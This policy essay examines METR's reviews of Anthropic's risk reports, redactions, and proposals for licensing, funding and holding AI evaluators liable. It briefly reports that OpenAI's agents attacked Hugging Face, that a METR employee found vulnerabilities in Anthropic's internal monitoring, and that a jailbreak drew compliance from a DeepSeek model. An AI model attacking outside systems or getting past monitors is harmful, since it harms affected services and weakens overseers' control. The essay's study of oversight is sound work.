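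METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. Anthropic sets this threshold itself and had updated it since its previous risk report.

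METR published its own assessment of the acceleration on the same day. Its staff had worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Gyges had objected in September that METR doesn't have enough staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and about half a person-year is a small amount of work for assessing a company of that size.

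Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from METR's choices about how to analyse the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

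METR was fairly careful about weaker evidence. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, much as it had criticised Anthropic's survey in May. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, but called this figure very uncertain.

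### What Anthropic removed

METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

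Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, didn't dispute the assessment. Brinsa reports that he found many of METR's conclusions similar to his own and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check, but defended the redactions as commercially sensitive. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had already read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

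Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to competitors, and many people who worry about AI would also want those details kept secret. But a reader can't tell a redaction that protects a trade secret from one that hides a weak argument. METR could, because it saw the originals, and it described the effect of the redactions without endorsing Anthropic's reason for them.

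Redactions mattered much less in some of METR's other work. In the Frontier Risk Report on four developers, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, although it could have vetoed the whole review. That October review was much lighter because the three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

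A favourable review can be as reliable with a veto as without one. If the careful assessor from the example never softens anything, the same broken filters pass either way, and the figure for a published pass stays at 91%. But readers lose the warnings, because they can't tell a vetoed review from one that was never written. A reviewer who wants to be published also has a reason to soften the text in advance. If they do, favourable reviews become less reliable too.

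### What the record says about METR

To use METR's reviews in the calculation, a reader would need to know how often METR agrees with Anthropic when Anthropic is wrong. METR's main conclusions don't help much with this. In May and November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. No catastrophe followed, but that would also be the likely outcome if the risk were 5%.

METR's smaller findings are more useful, because an assessor who passed everything wouldn't have reported the miscounted survey answer, the gap in the argument, or the misleading "less than two". METR also says that one of its employees spent three weeks in March attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. These findings show that METR catches some errors. But nobody knows how many it missed, so we can't tell from the record whether it is closer to the careful assessor or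 the lenient one.

METR's criticisms probably deserve more weight than its agreement, because it depends on Anthropic for access. Suppose that an assessor eager to keep a developer happy fails only 2% of working filters and 40% of broken ones. A favourable report from this assessor should raise the start-up's belief from 70% to 79%, while an unfavourable one should lower it all the way to 10%. (Worried donors could push METR the other way, so this argument only goes so far.)

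Readers should also check what METR did in each case, because its name appears on assessments that differ greatly in the strength of their evidence. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. This assessment is useful, but it is much weaker evidence than METR's 11 weeks inside the company.

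### A certificate for the same company

Schellman, the firm that Desai runs, certified in January 2025 that Anthropic's system for managing AI met the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. This is compatible with everything METR criticised, because a company can have suitable policies, clear responsibilities and a regular process for assessing risks, and still count a missing survey answer as a "no".

Certificates like this usually take up a page or two, and the detailed audit report stays private. A reader of the certificate therefore sees almost no evidence, less than METR's readers see even after its redactions. Investors who read an accountant's opinion on Anthropic's financial statements are in largely the same position. In a clean opinion, the accountant concludes that the statements present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, but investors never see the working papers.

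Relying on an assessor's judgement is normal, but METR's November assessment is unusual because no outside inspector has a routine right to examine the files behind it. PCAOB inspectors can read the working papers behind a listed company's audit, and an accreditation body can review an accredited certifier's files. For the redacted evidence, readers can rely only on what METR and Anthropic say about it.

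Government evaluations vary in how easily outsiders can check them. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Another laboratory could check this with similar tests, because DeepSeek's weights are public. Outsiders usually can't test a model with private weights before its release, even when a government institute does.

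| | Accountant's opinion | Certificate | Non-profit evaluation | Government evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Do the accounts, or a stated claim about controls, meet set criteria? | Does the company follow required processes, or does a product pass set tests? | What can the model do, or does the developer's safety argument hold up? | What can the model do, especially in hacking, biology and other security matters? |
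| Evidence seen | Enough to support the opinion, or the accountant must modify it | Policies, records and interviews, sometimes with technical tests | Anything from ten days of testing to 11 weeks of internal data | Model access by agreement, or public weights |
| Freedom to publish | Public for a listed company's accounts, but a company can withhold a SOC 2 report | The company displays the certificate and keeps the audit report private | Depends on the agreement, which may allow redactions or a veto | The institute decides, within its agreement with the developer |
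| Checks on the assessor | PCAOB inspection for listed companies, peer review for most other work | An accreditation body or the owner of the scheme, if there is one | No regular outside inspection | Legislators and public auditors, who rarely examine the tests |
| Remedy for error | Good for clients and some investors, poor for most other readers | Mainly a contract claim by the client | Usually a public correction, with an untested chance of suing | Usually a correction, and almost no claim for financial loss in the US |

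### Investors, customers, regulators and the public

An investor should rely on the accountant for the accounts. The opinion covers figures that matter directly to the share price, inspectors can check the work, and people who buy in a public offering have an unusually strong claim if the audited accounts are false. The audit does not cover the safety of the models. METR's assessment is more useful for judging how quickly Anthropic's technology might change or attract new regulation, but an investor who gets that judgement wrong will probably have to bear the loss.

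A customer usually cares about one product. A hospital buying a chatbot can use a SOC 2 report to judge whether the supplier protects patient records, and a certificate to rule out suppliers with no proper process. To find out whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the hospital needs tests of the version it will buy, in the languages its patients speak. METR's research on long software tasks won't help much with that. For compensation, the hospital should probably look to its contract with the supplier before considering suing an assessor.

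Regulators can get more from a redacted report than anyone else, because some regulators can demand the missing parts. METR's table of the evidence it couldn't discuss is close to a list of documents to ask for. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the missing evidence, and endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A regulator can also ask a government institute to repeat a test that had worrying results, if the institute can get access to the model. Certificates are less useful to regulators, except to show which companies lack even basic processes.

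For the public, evaluations by non-profits and governments mostly serve as early warnings. A voter can't repeat METR's interviews or recalculate figures that Anthropic removed, but can reasonably conclude from the November assessment that AI progress at Anthropic had probably sped up, perhaps to about twice its earlier pace. The voter shouldn't treat that figure as precise, or a certificate on the company's website as evidence against it.

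## Which proposals would bring evaluators under professional rules, and who would bear the cost of error?

No outside inspector has a routine right to examine METR's files. Several groups want to give an inspector that right, but most of them say much less about who should pay when an assessor is wrong.

### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new body modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a private non-profit so that it could pay enough to compete for staff, but governments would approve its standards. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation if they broke the rules.

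Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of this kind. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, so some of them work for organisations that the new body would probably inspect. (Not every co-author endorses every recommendation.)

Besides reading files, the inspectors could have a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution readings in much the same way. A repeat audit would show much more about whether the first auditor was right, but it would be expensive, and the developer would have to reveal its secrets to more outsiders.

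The plan would also accredit individuals at several levels, with endorsements in specialisms such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work. Every report would state one of four "AI Assurance Levels". The first is roughly the best that evaluators do now, and at the fourth an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, which nobody yet knows how to do. Such labels would help readers distinguish METR's ten-day assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 from its 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

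There are few potential inspectors. Brundage et al. estimate that the specialist organisations and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, so many inspectors would be judging former colleagues. To address this, they propose filling much of the board from outside the AI and auditing industries, letting several governments appoint and remove its members, and training academics to do some of the auditing. This would help make the board independent, but its outside members would still have to rely on inspectors from within the field.

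No US law has created such a body. California came closest. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member standards commission. Its members would have included the state's attorney general, the president of its accountancy board, and representatives of business, workers, academia and civil society, according to an Assembly committee's analysis. The final law drops the commission and gives the work to an existing state agency, which must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

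David Manheim, Sammy Martin and colleagues made a narrower proposal in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024). They argue that publishing more auditing standards can do harm, because the standards conflict, people ignore them, and they soon become outdated as AI advances. They want a permanent board that keeps revising auditing methods, as similar bodies do in finance and in safety-critical industries such as aviation. Such a board could exist without the power to inspect or punish anyone. It would then be easier to create, but people could more easily ignore it.

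Constant revision could also make it harder for a court to decide whether an evaluator was careless. If the board added tests in Welsh to its standard in June, an evaluator who left them out in May shouldn't be liable for that. Accountants deal with this by giving each standard an effective date, and an AI board could do the same. The board is still a proposal, although the government institutes' shared guide and the evaluators' own AEF-1 already cover a little of what it would do.

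### Licensed verifiers

Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a model with more competition. A government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), which work out how to test for it. Developers then choose among the licensed organisations. Fathom sponsored SB 813, and its idea has spread quickly, though mostly in voluntary or unfinished form:

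- **California:** SB 813 is now law, and Governor Newsom released a plan for carrying out the new AI laws on 18 November, which Fathom (2026) welcomed as reflecting many of its own recommendations.
- **Virginia:** Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027, after the state's study, according to the Transparency Coalition.
- **Connecticut:** The legislature passed a voluntary pilot this year, as Fathom reports.
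- **Minnesota:** A bill before the Minnesota Legislature would license IVOs and set up an advisory council.
- **Congress:** Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July to build a competitive market of verifiers, according to Fathom (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have large developers hire federally licensed IVOs.

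The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to reintroduce it.

Competition between licensed evaluators could reward lax testing. If three organisations offer to test a chemical-weapons filter, the developer may prefer the one least likely to find a problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

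Defenders of the model can reply that a licence sets a minimum standard. Under SB 813, California could suspend an independent verification organization (IVO) even for poor record-keeping or cybersecurity lapses, and each IVO would have to report changes in its funding every year. But SB 813 would also let developers pay their IVO at market rates and wouldn't require anyone to repeat an IVO's tests, so a lenient IVO with good records might keep its licence for years.

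Business groups complain instead that California has moved too early. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405, the law that creates a registry of AI auditors, "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging auditors. She expected a registry without such standards to produce inconsistent audits and distrust. The timetable partly addresses this objection, since the criteria for IVOs are due a year before the registry opens in 2029. But registered auditors have to follow recognised industry standards only to the extent that suitable ones exist.

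*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) contains a similar objection to the Illinois law, that it describes a profession that doesn't exist yet. That's true, but few people will train for years to become AI auditors if nobody has to hire one. Illinois has at least allowed until 2028 for the first audits.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. An auditor can check a bicycle maker's sales a year later because the company recorded each one as it happened. But if a developer's staff saw a worrying test result in March and decided to ignore it, an IVO that arrives in September may find no record of the decision. Licensing can't solve this problem, but a law could require developers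 to keep such records, whoever the assessor is.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly analysis quotes at length, proposes requiring each large developer to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, then publish a review stating any important disagreement and whether the redactions were appropriate. Apart from protecting confidential information, the developer generally couldn't restrict what the evaluator published.

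This would give METR a legal basis for much of what it now does by agreement. It would also make Anthropic's competitors pay for a kind of scrutiny that Anthropic already accepts. That would give Anthropic a commercial advantage, but it isn't a reason to reject the idea. The developer would still choose its evaluator, so the worry about lenient assessors applies here too.

Dario Amodei went further in an essay the same month, arguing that the government should be able to block a model that fails safety tests, as it can with an unsafe aircraft. If a model couldn't go on sale without an evaluator's approval, the evaluator would probably face more legal risk, because it would be in much the same position as the aircraft inspector in *Perrett*.

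### Assessors who want rules

Some firms that hope to work under the White House Accord want rules for themselves. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, independent review of assessors' work, and disclosure of assessors' commercial ties before an assessment starts, when a client can still choose someone else.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, writing for Federal News Network, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, he also accepts that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business", and wants accreditors to oversee the audit firms and check that they follow the rules.

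Both firms sell this kind of work and already hold accreditations that new rules might require. Strict entry requirements would therefore keep out some of their competitors, perhaps including small technical teams that are better at making a chatbot fail. The rules could still be good, but testing applicants' skill directly would be a sensible way to limit the firms' advantage. For example, examiners could plant flaws in a test system and see which applicants find them.

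The December commitments that Stan lists include none of this, so this month any of the six companies could hire an auditor who meets none of Desai's conditions.

### Britain starts with ethics

The British government chose a slower route in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025. The department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting firms. It saw most promise in certifying or registering professionals, but thought the field was too young to start immediately. It planned to bring together professional and standards bodies to write first a voluntary code of ethics, then a description of the skills an assessor needs. It also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques.

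As the roadmap stands, nobody in Britain needs a licence to sell AI assurance. Careless assessors are the least likely to sign a voluntary code, so the roadmap offers little protection to a hospital that hires one. The government argues that an early examination might certify people in methods that soon go out of date. This is a good reason to delay technical certificates, but not to keep the ethics code voluntary, because an evaluator who is negotiating for a job with the developer has the same conflict of interest whatever the latest testing method is.

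### One ethics code for several professions

Accountants have already had to write rules for work that they share with other professions. Many companies publish reports on their carbon emissions and other environmental effects. Some hire an accounting firm to check the figures, while others hire engineers or a certification body. For years, two assessors doing the same job could be subject to quite different independence rules.

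In January 2025 the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants published ethics standards for sustainability assurance that are meant for anyone who does this work. They use the same five threats as the accountants' code and set independence rules as demanding as those for financial audits. If an engineer designed the system that measures a listed cement company's emissions, the engineer's firm generally couldn't give assurance on the measurements, just as an accounting firm couldn't audit accounts it had prepared. A companion standard, ISSA 5000, covers how to do the work. Most of the ethics rules apply to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

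The board's rules bind engineers only if a law, regulator, accreditor or contract requires compliance. The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that accredit certifiers, has agreed to require certifiers to use the ethics standards for this work. ISSA 5000 requires assessors to follow those standards or rules at least as demanding.

Something similar could work for AI. The ethics board could add a part on AI assessment to its code, and California could require every registered auditor to follow it. Marlowe Pike would then have to follow the same rules whether it was a security company or an accounting firm.

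Evaluators might reasonably object that accountants would be writing rules for a field they don't know well. The accountants' code wasn't designed for an assessor who needs the developer's permission to see the product, or who accepts free tokens. But the board wrote separate rules for sustainability work and could also write new ones on access. Neither the board nor any government has adopted a shared code of this kind for AI. Even a good code would cover only conduct, so an independent assessor could still leave out a necessary test, such as testing in Welsh.

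### Who should hire and pay the assessor

None of the main US laws changes the client-pays model. SB 813 expressly allows it, and Illinois leaves each developer to hire its own auditor. Several proposals would separate the developer's payment from the choice of assessor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Where the money comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | The developer | The developer | Lenient assessors may win more work |
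| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Voluntary contributions from developers | Developers can stop contributing |
| Levy | A regulator or fund | Compulsory payments from developers | Needs a law, and exposes the budget to politics |
| Insurer pays | The insurer | Developers' premiums | The insurer may ignore losses it doesn't cover |
| Assignment by a third party | A regulator or fund | Any of the above | There are few assessors to choose from |

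*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company that spent $40 billion would contribute $20 million, enough to pay for 40 assessments at $500,000 each. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors, rotate them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

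Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, could provide the initial funding. That would be quick, but a company angry about one report could refuse to pay for the next. A levy would remove this threat by making payment compulsory. The PCAOB gets most of its money from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers. But those fees pay for the PCAOB's inspectors, and each company still pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for many more AI audits, but they don't recommend any payment model until there is better evidence.

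The fund or levy would have to cover computing as well as salaries. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. If a fund had paid only for METR's staff, METR would still have had to ask OpenAI for the credits.

Insurers seem to be better customers for an honest assessment because they lose money if they believe a false one, which is why Brundage and colleagues find insurer payment attractive. But an insurer that has sold a developer $50 million of cover loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $100 million or $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay for tests that only show how far losses would exceed its cover. Some insurers are also trying to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. Insurer payment therefore seems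 better suited to common failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong prices, than to risks such as chemical weapons.

An experiment in Gujarat provides some support for having a third party assign assessors, but it tested assignment only together with other reforms. AI assessors are too scarce for a simple lottery to be practical. A regulator could instead keep a short list for each specialism and choose one of, say, three biology teams for a two-year term. The developer could object to a team for a documented security reason but couldn't choose the replacement. No US law gives anyone the power to assign assessors to frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act takes the opposite approach by relying on a competitive market.

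### A $500,000 job and a $1 billion mistake

Changing who pays the fee doesn't determine who bears the cost of a mistake. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that victims always sue and prove their case.

An evaluator charges $500,000 to test a chemical-weapons filter. There is a 0.1% chance that it will carelessly miss a flaw and that somebody will use the flaw to cause $1 billion of harm. If the evaluator had to pay for all of it, its expected liability would be twice its fee:

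0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million

If a law or contract capped its liability at $5 million, the figure would be far smaller:

0.001 × $5 million = $5,000

Now suppose $200,000 of extra tests would halve the chance of a miss, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The tests would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, so a careful evaluator should run them. Judge Hand, who decided the tugboat case, later proposed roughly this comparison as a test for negligence. Whether the evaluator gains by running the extra tests depends on how much it could lose from a miss.

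| What the evaluator could lose | Expected liability | Saved by the $200,000 of extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, with the money to pay it | $1 million | $500,000 |
| $5 million, because of a cap | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| $3 million, because that is all it owns | $3,000 | $1,500 |

The best argument for full liability is that only an evaluator in the first row has a financial reason to run the extra tests. Full liability also gives victims another source of compensation, and it seems fair that someone who is paid to find a flaw and carelessly misses it should answer for the result.

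But an evaluator in the first row probably wouldn't accept the job. The fee would have to exceed $1 million to cover the expected liability alone. A large developer could afford that, but the evaluator would also have to accept a small chance of ruin, and might not find an insurer willing to sell it $1 billion of cover. It could instead test a less dangerous system, such as a program that writes marketing emails. Brundage and colleagues worry that evaluators will make this choice, because the most dangerous systems most need an outside assessor.

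The third row shows why a law imposing full liability may achieve less than intended. An evaluator with $3 million can't lose more than that, whatever a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Because the same job carries an expected liability of $1 million for a rich accounting firm and $3,000 for a small evaluator, full liability could drive away the firms that can pay damages and leave the riskiest work to evaluators with too little money to pay them.

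Earlier cases on duty and causation suggest that real claims would often fail. If victims won only one time in ten, the rich firm's expected liability would fall to $100,000. The extra tests would then save it only $50,000, so even full liability wouldn't make them worth buying.

### A cap

A cap on liability lets an assessor know the most it could owe, insure against that amount and set a fee. More firms might then enter the market and take on dangerous systems they would otherwise refuse. Germany caps the liability of auditors of listed companies in this way, but only for ordinary negligence, so the cap doesn't protect a firm whose conduct is worse than that.

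The second row of the table shows the drawback of a $5 million cap, under which the evaluator would spend $200,000 on extra tests to save $2,500. In this example, the cap would have to reach $400 million before the extra tests paid for themselves, and few AI evaluators could pay or insure that much. A cap low enough for a small non-profit to survive is too low to influence how it tests for catastrophes. It may still affect its testing for smaller losses, such as $2 million at a hospital.

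Supporters of a cap can fairly answer that it would cost a small evaluator's victims little, because the evaluator couldn't pay large damages anyway. A large accounting firm could, so a cap that rises with the assessor's size or fee would suit both better than a single figure.

None of the US state laws on AI auditing caps assessors' liability, and a liability cap in a contract generally binds only the client.

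### A conditional safe harbour

People use "safe harbour" for two kinds of protection. One protects evaluators from developers who might sue them, close their accounts or cut off their access because of honest research. The other protects evaluators who followed the rules from claims by people harmed after a bad assessment. The first is much easier to justify because it doesn't take compensation away from victims.

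Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours with conditions. Testers would have to follow disclosed testing rules, report flaws responsibly and not steal or misuse sensitive information. If a dispute arose, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Developers could offer most of this protection now by publishing what testing they permit and promising not to retaliate. Fathom reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, has also called legal protection for independent evaluators one of the most useful things legislators could provide.

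Protecting evaluators from victims' claims needs more care. If completing a list of required tests is enough to protect them, they have little reason to try anything else, and an attacker can look for what the list leaves out. Liability can also narrow evaluations. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, cites a commenter who thought that audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors can be liable for false assurance.

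A good standard could limit this problem by requiring evaluators to improvise some attacks and explain in writing how they chose them. Someone would have to keep the standard current, which is a reason to create a standards board before a safe harbour. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 gives assessors a safe harbour. Under SB 813, though, breaking one of its standards isn't enough on its own to make anyone liable.

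### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would let an assessor with little money pay at least part of a claim. The EU's AI Act already requires it for most certifiers. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that he wants insurance designed for AI auditors to replace the general professional policies they buy now. This would benefit him as a buyer, as well as anyone with a valid claim against his firm.

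An insurer may also make its customers more careful by inspecting their methods and charging the sloppy ones more. That incentive depends on the size of the policy. A $10 million policy would cover only 1% of the $1 billion loss in the example, so the extra tests would save the insurer $5,000 in expected payments, and it wouldn't offer anything near a $200,000 discount for them.

Insurers also have almost no record of claims against AI evaluators to base prices on. They might charge so much that non-profits stop testing, or exclude catastrophes and cover only small mistakes. Requiring only a low minimum of cover would be a safer start, and an industry fund could buy one policy for every accredited assessor. No US state law on AI auditing yet requires assessors to have insurance.

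### When neither the developer nor the assessor pays

The effect of any protection for evaluators depends on whether victims can also recover from the developer. Suppose the $1 billion disaster occurs, the evaluator was careless, and a cap limits its share to $5 million. If the developer is also liable and has the money, the victims can recover the rest from it. If the developer can escape liability by pointing to its clean assessment, the victims recover $5 million and bear the other $995 million themselves.

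The final version of SB 813 avoids that second outcome, because a clean audit doesn't decide the lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues think the case for protecting developers from liability is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that even the best safeguards couldn't plausibly prevent. They warn that giving developers broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

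Keeping the developer liable also makes sense because it can repair a weak filter or delay the release, whereas the evaluator can only report the problem. The developer also earns far more from the model. But a start-up developer may be no more able than METR to pay $1 billion, so victims of a catastrophe might still need government help or a compulsory fund.

### Combinations that work and combinations that don't

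Full liability for developers works well with a cap or a conditional safe harbour for assessors. Victims can claim against the developer, the richer party, and assessors have less reason to refuse dangerous work. But the combination gives assessors no reason to run extra tests.

Inspection could give evaluators a financial reason to run the extra tests. Suppose inspectors have a one in ten chance of noticing that an evaluator skipped them, and that losing its accreditation would cost the evaluator $3 million in future income. Skipping the tests then has an expected cost of $300,000, which is more than the $200,000 it saves. For the same small evaluator, the expected cost of a lawsuit was only $1,500. Inspection is a stronger deterrent because inspectors can act without waiting for a disaster that will probably never happen. But this depends on inspectors knowing which tests a careful evaluator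 would run, and being willing to remove an evaluator's accreditation when there are few replacements.

A pooled fund or levy would fit with this, since the body that inspects assessors would know which ones deserve more work. But that body should probably not choose the assessors as well, because inspectors who had assigned METR to Anthropic, for example, might be slow to admit that METR had done the job badly.

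Other proposals conflict with each other. Developers can't freely choose among competing IVOs if a regulator assigns one to them. Broadly shielding developers from liability undermines proposals for insurers to pay for testing, because a developer that can't be held liable has much less reason to buy insurance, and its insurer has less reason to pay for an honest test. Strict accreditation could shrink an already small field, though allowing unaccredited testers to work in limited roles for a few years would lessen that effect.

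The most immediate conflict is in Illinois, where limits on what auditors may record and keep would make later inspection difficult. Inspectors could read the audit file at the developer's office if the law required the developer to keep it there and give them access. The first Illinois audits are due in 2028, so legislators have about a year to add those requirements.
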